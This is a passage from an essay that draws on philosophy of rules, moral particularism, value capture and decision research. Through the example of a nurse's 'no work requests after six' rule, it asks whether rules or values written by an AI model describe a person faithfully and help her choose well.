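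Nobody can remove these errors and still have a rule in Schauer's sense. He says a rule exists only to the extent that people treat the generalisation as a reason to act even where it gives the wrong result. If they set it aside whenever following it would defeat its purpose, they have only a rule of thumb. As DeCew puts it in a review of Schauer's book, over- and under-inclusive rules aren't defective, but each counterexample raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

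The nurse would face this question repeatedly. Suppose she answers her colleague's call, then the next week another colleague wants to talk about a death on the ward, and the week after that her manager describes a staffing gap as a crisis. If she writes every exception into the rule, she adds clauses about distress and about managers, and she needs judgment to apply each one. If she makes exceptions without writing them down, she is back to deciding call by call, and her manager has learned that she gives in when he sounds worried enough. If she makes no exceptions, the rule protects her from her manager, but her colleagues go without her help.

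Schauer describes an intermediate approach, which he calls rule-sensitive particularism. The person weighs everything that matters in each case, including the value of having a rule. Before answering her colleague, the nurse would consider whether doing so would make it harder to refuse the manager next time. This seems the most sensible way to treat a personal rule, but she would lose much of what she wanted from the list because she would have to think about every call.

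Schauer defends legal rules largely as a way to allocate power. An officer enforcing a 55 mph limit decides how fast a car was going, but one told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what is too fast. Personal rules allocate power too. If the nurse writes hers on a quiet Sunday, she takes the decision away from her tired self on Thursday evening, which may be wise. But if an assistant chose the rule and she accepted it after a quick read, some of that power has gone to the assistant.

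### Whether good judgment must follow a pattern

Generalists think morality is best understood through principles, and particularists deny this. Many particularists rely on holism, the view that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism holds that principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might lead her into error. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, still lets a principle serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have, as Smith (2006) notes in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*.

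One generalist reply is that good judgment has to follow some pattern, or nobody could learn it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, begin with someone who judges an action wrong when she hears that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more people died as a result. Her verdicts change with the description. People also learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. It is hard to see how they could do this if right actions had nothing in common that anyone could describe.

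Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, concludes that this argument gives no compelling reason to believe that right actions share a describable feature, and that particularism remains viable. McDowell had discussed a similar puzzle about learning decades earlier. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases, with some explanation, and the pupil goes on to handle new ones. Supposing the pupil guessed a hidden formula makes this harder to explain, because he would need an extraordinary talent for guessing. McDowell thinks the examples change which similarities the pupil notices, and that this works because teacher and pupil already share so much.

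Brad Hooker, who defends a rule-based moral theory, gives a more practical reply in the essay *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000). He argues that people need to rely on one another, and can't easily rely on someone who thinks a promise might count for nothing in the next case. His point holds on the ward, where the nurse's manager and colleagues can plan around a rule they know about, but not around her sensitivity to the situation. This favours having a rule that other people know, but it doesn't favour any particular rule.

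The nurse doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the pattern could be too complicated for her list, just as native speakers follow grammatical patterns that few of them could write out. Generalists often distinguish a standard, which explains why actions are right or wrong, from a guide, which helps people decide from day to day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains success but is little help to an investor, who does better with "have a diversified portfolio". The nurse's rules are guides, so a generalist can agree that they have exceptions.

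### When unwritten judgment deserves trust

A better objection to relying on tacit judgment is that it may be nothing more than prejudice or habit. McDowell says that arguments over hard cases tend to end with one person telling the other, "You simply aren't seeing it", but a bigot can say that too. Suppose the nurse always answers calls from colleagues she likes and lets the others ring. She might sincerely describe this as knowing who really needs her. If she had to write down her rule as "I answer my friends", she would see what she was doing, and so would anyone she showed it to. McDowell can accept much of this, because he thinks people can argue about hard cases by redescribing them or by asking what a concept is for, even though such arguments aren't proofs.

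Ryle tried to separate skill from habit. Drill produces a habit, as when a circus seal learns a trick, while someone who has been trained can recognise and correct her own mistakes. The difference is real, but a nurse can't tell whether she has a skill or a habit just from how sure she feels.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out a better test of when to trust intuition. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree on many issues but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the person has learned. Intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that are reliably connected to what happens next, and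 the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

When these conditions are missing, confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident. When the available cues are weak, simple formulas often predict better than people do.

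Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and drew up a list of cues. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and then used it to train new staff. Tacit judgment can therefore be examined, and a useful part of it can be written down. But the researchers got their list by going through real cases in detail with skilled nurses, which is very different from asking for ten rules.

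Kahneman and Klein were writing about professional judgment, and everyday moral decisions only partly meet their conditions. They mention that anyone can hear tension or fatigue in a familiar voice on the phone. The nurse has had thousands of chances to learn what distress sounds like, and she usually finds out soon afterwards whether she was right. But no later event shows her whether her colleague's need mattered more than her evening. If she doesn't answer, she never learns what would have happened if she had, and a colleague she has hurt may not tell her.

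Some feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true. Similarly, if the nurse decides that her colleagues don't need her in the evenings and stops answering their calls, they will stop calling, and she will seem to have been right.

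She may therefore be good at hearing that someone is in trouble and less good at deciding how much of her life to give them. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven ability fractionated expertise, and they think nearly all professionals have it. A rule about her evenings could help with the part she is less good at. However, if the rule keeps her from picking up the phone at all, she never hears her colleague's voice and can't use the judgment she has most reason to trust.

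### How a simple version of a value takes over

So far, the rule has served the nurse's values badly without changing them. A simple statement of a value can also replace the value itself. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who both wore Fitbit step counters. John and Shelley wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear number for steps and no similar measure for the other two.

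Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, has three parts. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings, often an institution, present her with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. She doesn't modify that version, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in the relevant part of her life. She may have adopted it willingly. It isn't value capture if she adapts a value from her family or religion to her own life, or if she uses a simple measure as a tool and remains in control of it.

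Sometimes the simple version replaces how a person describes her values, as when someone who entered a career for joy now says she is in it for the money. Nguyen thinks another form, application capture, is just as common. For example, an academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding, but judge how her work is going by how often others cite it. Asking her what she values wouldn't reveal the change.

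Simple versions attract people partly because people tend to believe things that are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that even a more legible typeface makes a claim more convincing. Simple versions are also easy to explain. The nurse can quickly tell her manager "no work requests after six", but she would need a long time to explain which calls leave her feeling used. Being able to explain herself may then give her the impression that she understands herself. Nguyen also compares clear values to the goals in a game, where players know exactly what to do and how well they are doing, which is a relief because in most of life people don't know either.

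Making a statement portable also removes information from it. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter: people in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could work with it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant government, but acreage doesn't measure how many people the land will feed.

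Nguyen argues mainly about measures of this kind, which institutions must keep rigid so that they can compare people and places. Someone with a Fitbit can't change how it counts steps. But an assistant's list may draw on the nurse's own chats, and she can rewrite any line of it, so the comparison with institutional metrics is weaker than it first appears. If value capture still occurs, it is because she left the list as it was, and she may see little reason to change a list that seems to describe her personally.

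Nguyen's account fits much better once a list turns into a scoring system. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes the simplified version as "typically quantified". Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to turn her rules into a tracker that gives her a point for each evening without a work request and sets a target of five points a week. If she answers her colleague, she now misses a point and gets nothing for having helped. She would still say that she cares about her colleagues, but she would use the total to judge whether she had a good week.

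Some scores do require reflection. Users of the GROW coach have to think about what matters to them to rate themselves honestly, whereas the nurse can count her evenings without doing so.

### Adopting a simple goal on purpose

People can also use simple goals knowingly, and Nguyen agrees that they often should. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop can't think through everything she means by health each morning, so she aims for a number of steps. After a few months, she asks whether she feels better, and she keeps, changes or drops the target. This isn't value capture, because she still judges the target by her fuller idea of health. Many people buy step counters for this kind of help with motivation, and Nguyen doesn't claim that even value capture always does more harm than good.

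It is hard to keep checking. Nguyen has heard many people say that they began wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both. This evidence is anecdotal, but a similar case involving governments is better documented. When the United Nations began ranking countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index, the committee responsible warned clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and became very keen to move up. Knowing that a measure is crude evidently doesn't stop people from chasing it. The nurse's case is different, though, because governments compete with each other in public and nobody ranks the nurse's evenings against anyone else's.

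Someone who asked an assistant for values because she hadn't worked out her own will find the list harder to check, since she has no fuller idea to compare it with. But she can still learn from living by it. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out goals and learn from how their lives go, with interest and boredom as evidence. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he pursued the usual goal of climbing harder and harder routes and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and came home happy.

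This kind of revision works best for goals that mainly affect the person who holds them. The nurse will know within weeks whether her rule makes her lonely or bored. But if it makes her comfortable and burdens her colleagues, her own feelings will give her a reason to keep it.

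## When written rules and decision aids improve choices

A nurse's choices can vary with how tired she is. Some evenings she gives in to her manager because she is too tired to argue, and on others she doesn't answer a friend's call for the same reason. A written rule would be the same every evening. A rule that ignores distress would miss what she can hear in a colleague's voice, but seventy years of research on prediction suggest that consistency often matters more than this kind of subtlety.

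### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting from the same facts about a person. The clinical method relies on informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and concluded that the equations led to better decisions.

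*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones, made by formula. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially more accurate in only a few. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. A formula therefore doesn't always improve on an expert's prediction, but it is seldom much worse and it takes less time.

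The formulas don't need carefully chosen weights. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes argued that formulas with random weights outdo real judges, as long as each weight points in the right direction (good exam marks must count in an applicant's favor). In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Dawes argued for giving every consideration equal weight. On this view, most of the benefit comes from picking the relevant considerations and applying them every time. If the same holds for personal rules, the most important step is picking the considerations, which the nurse left to the assistant.

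Meehl also explained when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but his neighbour knows that he broke his leg this morning. The neighbour should ignore the equation. Similarly, a colleague in crisis justifies an exception to the nurse's six o'clock rule. However, Meehl and his collaborators later warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make too many exceptions and end up less accurate than the formula alone.

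### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Researchers usually fit such equations to recorded outcomes, like which prisoners broke their parole. The nurse has no record of which evening calls she was right to answer, but a technique called bootstrapping works without one. It fits a formula to a person's own decisions and then uses the formula in place of the person.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist read 861 psychiatric patients' results on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Goldberg then calculated how much weight each psychologist had given to the questionnaire's eleven scales, without using the patients' true diagnoses. Those weights made up a model of that psychologist.

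The models' ratings matched the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists' ratings did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28. Of the 29 models, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the cases, 72% of the models were more accurate than their psychologist on the rest.

According to Goldberg, the model can outperform the psychologist it copies because boredom, tiredness and distractions lead people to judge the same case differently on different occasions. This random variation can only make them less accurate. The model keeps the psychologist's general approach and removes the variation. It also keeps the psychologist's consistent mistakes, so if the psychologist gives too much weight to a misleading scale, the model will too.

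Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35, and replacing this average with a model did not improve the result. The nurse could do something equivalent by asking several people who know her and the ward what they would do. That takes longer than reading a rule, but it cancels out much of the variation in any one person's judgment.

### When the judge beats the model

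The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows what someone gains and loses by switching to a model of herself. It starts from a set of cues, which are pieces of information such as the questionnaire's scales. The judge's accuracy is the correlation between her judgments and the truth:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- Re measures how predictable the truth is. It is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
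- Rs measures how closely the judge follows a formula. It is the correlation between her judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- G measures how well her weights match the right ones. It is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
- C measures valid knowledge that the formula misses. It is the correlation between the part of her judgments that her formula can't explain and the part of the truth that the best formula can't explain.

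A model of the judge has an accuracy of G·Re because it applies her weights with perfect consistency. Whether it improves on her judgment depends on why her Rs is below 1. She may be erratic, or she may be using real information missing from the cues or a combination of cues that a simple sum can't express. If she is only erratic, C is zero and the model is more accurate, but if she knows something the model leaves out, C is positive and she may be more accurate.

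Suppose that G is 0.9, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8. The model scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If C is zero, the judge scores 0.63 × 0.8 = 0.504. Her extra knowledge adds C × √0.51 × √0.36, or about 0.43 × C. She matches the model when C reaches 0.126 ÷ 0.43, which is about 0.29. Above that, using the model makes her decisions worse. Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of 0.08, and by the same calculation they needed about 0.13 to match their models.

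A C of 0.29 is high compared with what most researchers have found. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected results from 259 task settings. On average, judges had an accuracy of 0.55, models of those judges had an accuracy of 0.64, and C was 0.05. But Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero for the many laboratory papers that didn't report it. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges. It was also higher when judges had to find or interpret the cues themselves (0.13) than when researchers gave them the values (0.03). The nurse on the phone has to find or interpret the cues herself, since nobody gives her a distress score.

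*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) analysed 52 tasks, excluding studies that gave judges feedback. Models beat novices by 0.12 on average but experts by only 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) included zero. So a formula would probably help the nurse more with refusing her manager, where she is a beginner, than with recognising distress.

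Her ten rules are not a model of this kind, though. In the settings that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, each person made 88 judgments on average. To build a comparable model of the nurse, someone would have to log perhaps a hundred evening calls, recording the hour, the caller, how upset the caller sounded and whether the nurse answered. In that model, a crisis could outweigh a late hour. The rule "No work requests after six" depends only on the hour, and it comes from what she typed to an assistant, not from a record of what she did.

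### What would make a value accurate

The lens model needs a truth to compare judgments with, and values don't obviously have one. Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for cases where nobody has reliable outcomes, and *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, a 1981 paper by the economist Colin Camerer, recommends it where the outcome is "missing or vague". But a patient has a diagnosis even if nobody has written it down, while there may be no comparable fact about whether the nurse should have put her colleague's need above her evening. Without such a fact, the only term anyone could calculate for her is Rs, her consistency, and she could be perfectly consistent in following a bad rule.

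Kaufmann and Wittmann found four tasks in which researchers had used somebody's opinion as the standard in place of the truth, such as one physician's view of how ill patients were. Models beat judges by 0.03 in these tasks, but the confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.25, so we can conclude almost nothing about whether models help when the standard is an opinion.

A more promising standard, close to reflective endorsement, is what the nurse would decide if she were rested and well informed and had heard from the people affected. By this standard, giving in to her manager because she is tired is an error, and a rule could reduce such errors. But if she would also want, on reflection, to respond to the fear in a colleague's voice, her ability to hear it counts as knowledge that the rule leaves out, and C is no longer zero.

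Researchers who study medical choices mostly judge them by whether they match the values people state. This works only if the stated values are the person's own. If an AI assistant wrote the statement, even a perfect match shows only that the person followed it.

### Decision aids that leave the weighing to the patient

In many medical decisions, the right choice depends on the patient's preferences, such as how much she minds a scar or fears a relapse. A patient decision aid sets out the options, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each, and helps the patient work out what matters to her. The current Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

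People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely as others to make an informed choice that matched their values, based on the 21 trials that measured this outcome. The reviewers rated this evidence as moderately certain. They had high certainty that the aids made people less undecided about their personal values, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and did not affect regret. People who used aids were also less likely to leave the decision to a clinician.

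The comparison group received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing at all, according to Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the facts in the aids rather than from reflection on values. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, separated these effects by reviewing trials of values clarification methods, which are exercises that help people work out what matters to them in a particular decision. For example, a patient might rank side effects by importance or divide a fixed number of points among the outcomes she cares about.

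A review found 33 articles with trials of 43 exercises meant to help people work out what matters to them. The exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by four percentage points (confidence interval two to six), compared with no exercise or with only encouraging people to think about their values. They also slightly reduced how conflicted people felt. The exercises that best matched choices to values asked people to rate what mattered to them and then calculated which option fitted those ratings.

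The benefit is modest, and some of the pooled results varied a lot between trials. In 18 of the 43 trials, people only imagined facing the decision. An exercise about hormone therapy after menopause had no effect on how clear women were about their values or on whether their choices matched them. In a trial of people with advanced cancer, open discussion improved communication about future care but increased their distress.

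People may also choose in line with their values without feeling clearer about them. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 people with a history of other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for lung cancer. One group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments, and software then showed them which features had mattered most in their answers. They preferred the treatment that fitted their values more often than the other groups did, but they felt no clearer about those values than people who had done no values exercise.

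This finding about fit is tentative, because the researchers hadn't planned to look for it. They also inferred people's values from the comparisons in one group and from a ranking in the others, which could have produced the difference. But people in all three groups, including those who had only read the information, rated their own clarity at over 80 out of 100. So the nurse's sense that her ten rules describe her well is weak evidence that they do.

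In all these exercises, someone else decides which considerations the person will see. In the lung cancer study, medical professionals, patients and researchers agreed on the wording, and each participant then supplied the weights. Dawes describes a similar arrangement in Denver, where the police wanted a more powerful bullet and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, but did not decide how much each should count. People disagreed about which mattered most, so the analysts weighted them equally, and the city accepted a bullet that did better than the standard one on all three.

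The nurse's assistant chose the considerations and decided how much each should count. Its rules also apply to decisions nobody has described yet, whereas a patient weighs one choice with the options in front of her. The trials give good reason to help people think through a particular decision, but they don't show that anyone benefits from adopting general rules somebody else has written.

### Rules that protect people from themselves

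Much of the nurse's wavering may be quite regular, though research on prediction treats it as random. Week after week, she is sure at noon that she will refuse her manager's next request, and at seven she gives in. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such reversals by how people value future rewards. On his account, they roughly divide a reward's size by one plus a multiple of the delay, so a reward looks much bigger when it is very close.

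Suppose giving in brings the nurse 55 units of relief at once, while refusing brings 100 units of rest a day later. Suppose also that she values each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Ten days ahead, giving in looks worth 55 ÷ 11 = 5 and refusing looks worth 100 ÷ 12 ≈ 8.3, so she plans to refuse. When the phone rings, giving in is worth 55 and refusing only 50, so she gives in.

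She can escape this by treating tonight's answer as a precedent. If she expects to do the same when the manager calls next week and the week after, she is choosing between three evenings of giving in and three of refusing. Valued from tonight, giving in all three times is worth about 65.5 and refusing is worth about 67.4, so she now refuses. A personal rule works by linking choices in this way. It needs a sharp boundary, because a vague one makes it easy to decide that tonight doesn't count. "After six" is a sharp boundary, and it would work just as well if a stranger had picked it, which is probably the best argument for letting an assistant write a rule.

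Ainslie also describes the drawbacks of such rules. A person may come to care more about the precedent a choice sets than about the choice itself. She may take a single lapse as proof that the whole rule has failed, which makes the next lapse more likely. She may also avoid noticing her lapses, because each one can do so much damage.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) how rules become too rigid. In their mathematical model, people don't remember well how tempted they were or why they gave in, so they judge their willpower by what they did. If the nurse breaks her rule, she therefore loses some confidence that she can keep it. The prospect of that loss helps her refuse her manager, but it may also stop her from answering her colleague, because a month later she may not remember whether the crisis was a good reason or an excuse. The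 economists use the same mechanism to explain miserliness and workaholism, in which people keep to a rule long after it has stopped serving them.

They also find that outside constraints can weaken self-control, because people learn little about their willpower when they have no choice but to resist. The nurse can still break a written list. If she also had the assistant screen her calls, she might never learn whether she could say no herself.

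### Goals that people hold as their own

A rule may help a person control her behavior and still serve a goal she doesn't care about. In *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being* (1999), the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked students to list their personal goals and say why they pursued each one. A student might pursue a goal because of outside pressure, because she would feel guilty if she didn't, because she believed it was important, or because she enjoyed it. Sheldon and Elliot call a goal self-concordant to the extent that belief and enjoyment outweigh pressure and guilt.

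Students put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, so they achieved more of them. Achieving these goals also improved their well-being more than achieving other goals did, which Sheldon and Elliot trace to daily experiences of acting freely, being capable and feeling close to others. The research followed students over time but didn't assign goals at random, so something else about the students or their goals could explain part of the result.

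This measure is based on why someone pursues a goal now, not where the goal came from. A rule written by an assistant could therefore score well if the nurse believes in it. But the students had listed their own goals, so the research doesn't show how often people come to care about goals someone else drafted for them. If the nurse keeps her rule mainly because she would think less of herself for breaking it, she has the self-control Bénabou and Tirole describe, but Sheldon and Elliot would count her motive as guilt.

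### When an AI-written rule is likely to help

*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) recommends replacing forecasters with models of their own judgments in complex situations, where those judgments are unreliable but have some validity. Research on decision aids and self-control adds further conditions for when written rules help, and AI-written values meet some of them much better than others.

| An explicit rule helps most when | Do AI-written values meet this condition? |
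|---|---|
| Similar decisions keep coming up | Sometimes. A rule about evening requests does, but a general principle such as "be true to yourself" covers situations that have little in common. |
| The person decides inconsistently, or gives in to temptations she later regrets | Often. People may ask for rules for exactly this reason. |
| The rule reflects what she values | Uncertain. Chats leave out much of what a person cares about, and applying a mistaken rule consistently makes things worse. |
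| She would notice little at the time that the rule leaves out | Rarely, for rules about other people. Their needs often show only in the moment. |
| Something reveals when the rule has failed | Rarely. If she judges her choices by the list, she can't use them to test it. |
| She would keep the rule because she believes in it | Possibly, but only she can find out, and it may take months. |

The six o'clock rule works well by this table's criteria when the manager calls about the rota. The request is familiar, the nurse knows that she tends to give in, and nothing in his voice is likely to change what she should do. The rule works badly when a colleague calls in crisis. "No rota work after six" would keep the boundary clear and still let her answer the phone. An assistant could have written that version just as easily, but it would have needed information about which calls she regretted taking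 to choose it over the original.

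## How an AI's wording can change the values it describes

The nurse might have accepted either "no work requests after six" or "no rota work after six" as a fair account of what she cares about, even though the two rules would lead her to treat the same phone call differently. If so, her acceptance doesn't show which rule describes her. The third premise is that an assistant alters a value by choosing what to include and how to phrase it, so that the person ends up following something else. This assumes that the nurse had a definite value before the assistant worded it, but some values may not be definite until somebody puts them into words.

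### Putting a value into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor uses "articulation" to mean finding words for a sense of what matters that is still confused or half-formed. In the essay *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argues that articulation changes what it describes. In his example, a man sees his fight against obesity as a matter of dignity until someone persuades him to see it as a matter of which choice will satisfy him more. He may still want to eat less, but he experiences the struggle differently, because he now sees giving in as a loss of satisfaction rather than as degrading.

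Taylor still thinks some wordings are better than others, since an articulation can distort what it describes, and he holds people partly responsible for the ones they settle for. Suppose the nurse typed "I can't keep doing this" after a bad week. One draft might describe this as a value of rest, and another as a value of fairness, since she is the only person on the ward who ever says yes to extra shifts. The first would lead her to ask for fewer shifts, and the second to ask that others take their turn. Both fit what she typed. If she hadn't yet decided what was bothering her, she may settle on the explanation in whichever draft she reads.

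Psychologists reached a similar idea by studying gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the other had a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but then demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

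Slovic later described such preferences as constructed. People without a ready answer build one from whatever the question makes prominent, and a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. Few people have deep convictions about small bets, but the nurse cared about her colleagues long before anyone asked her to say so. She may not have decided how much of her evening to give them, in which case she takes that answer from her list.

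### Reasons that are easy to give

Asking the nurse to explain herself first might not produce a better list. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others only rated them. The average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who only rated the jams and 0.11 for those who gave reasons first.

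*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), by Wilson and colleagues, measured how happy people were with their choices later, which is a better test of taste than agreement with experts. In the study, 43 women chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous picture. Only 5% of those who simply chose took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of those who first wrote about their reasons. A few weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less happy with their posters. Wilson's explanation is that people shift their preferences to match the reasons they manage to put into words, and they find it easier to say why a picture is funny than why a painting pleases them.

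Both samples were small, and a correlation based on five jams is very noisy, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at an intuitive task, judging advertisements, but better at an analytical one. The trials of values clarification also found that structured reflection modestly improves the match between choices and values. So thinking about reasons is not generally harmful, but it seems to mislead people when what matters to them is hard to put into words. The nurse can easily type why evening calls are a nuisance, but would find it much harder to say why she would get out of bed for one particular colleague. A list drawn from what she typed is likely to favor the reasons that were easy to state.

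### Defending an answer one never gave

People often fail to notice when someone else changes their stated values, and then argue for the changed version. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg demonstrated this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) with a trick survey, which asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When a participant turned the page, a hidden patch of glue lifted off two of the statements and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be forbidden. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, while 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

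Altered answers can have a lasting effect on people's views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues reversed some of 140 people's answers to political questions, and the participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their views on the same issues had moved toward the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. The effect looks reliable, though much of the evidence on moral and political views comes from this one Swedish group.

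The participants believed they had given the answers themselves. The nurse knows that an assistant wrote her list, which should make her more critical, but she also believes it came from her own chats. When she explains her new rule to her manager or her sister, she is doing what led the participants to keep believing the false answers.

People can also accept a description because it fits nearly everyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes giving 39 students a personality test and then handing each of them the same sketch, presented as an individual result. He had taken most of it from an astrology book, and the students rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5 on average. Many researchers have repeated the demonstration, and a 1985 review by D. H. Dickson and I. W. Kelly concluded that people accept such sketches more readily when the sketches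 are flattering and seem specific to them. "You give so much to others that you forget yourself" meets both conditions, but it would fit most hospital staff. The six o'clock rule is less open to this objection because it is specific enough that it could be wrong for a given person.

### When the AI's portrait and the person disagreed

The study by Yun and colleagues, in which an AI inferred 20 people's values from weeks of casual chat, included something close to a test of Forer's effect. An AI answered questions on each participant's behalf in four versions, based on different sources: the person's chats, their values questionnaire, random values, and the opposite of their own values. Participants rated the answers without knowing which version they were reading. On questions participants had written themselves, such as what love means to them, the chat-based answers scored 4.83 out of 6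 for being "like me", the random ones 3.70 and the opposite ones 2.27.

People could tell a portrait of themselves from a generic one, and could easily reject the reverse of their own. But the generic portrait still scored above the middle of the scale, and some participants explained that it was "nice" or general enough to cover anyone. An answer could also seem right because it held the person's view or because it copied their way of talking, and the ratings didn't separate the two. Participants commented on style more than on anything else. A rule in the nurse's own phrasing could therefore feel truer than the same rule in plain English.

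After the interviews, 13 of the 20 people agreed that AI can understand human values, but its accuracy gives less reason for confidence. For the value of forming one's own ideas (part of self-direction), about 75% of the AI's ratings fell within one point of the person's own. But after correcting for chance agreement, the score was 0.01, where zero means no better than chance. The AI's ratings were usually close because nearly everyone rated this value highly, but it could hardly tell who cared about it more. People's own answers about this value were also inconsistent, so the AI had no consistent answers to match. For tradition, which the AI tended to underrate, 54% of its ratings fell within one point, and the chance-corrected score was 0.15.

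Participants reacted to disagreements with the AI in very different ways, and some rejected its account outright. The AI had rated one man low on wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He laughed and called this "super forced." Another participant, a woman, had called herself "embarrassed to exist." The AI mistook this private feeling for a concern about her public image and gave her the top score for wanting to avoid being shamed. She had given herself three out of six, explaining that she didn't care much what other people thought.

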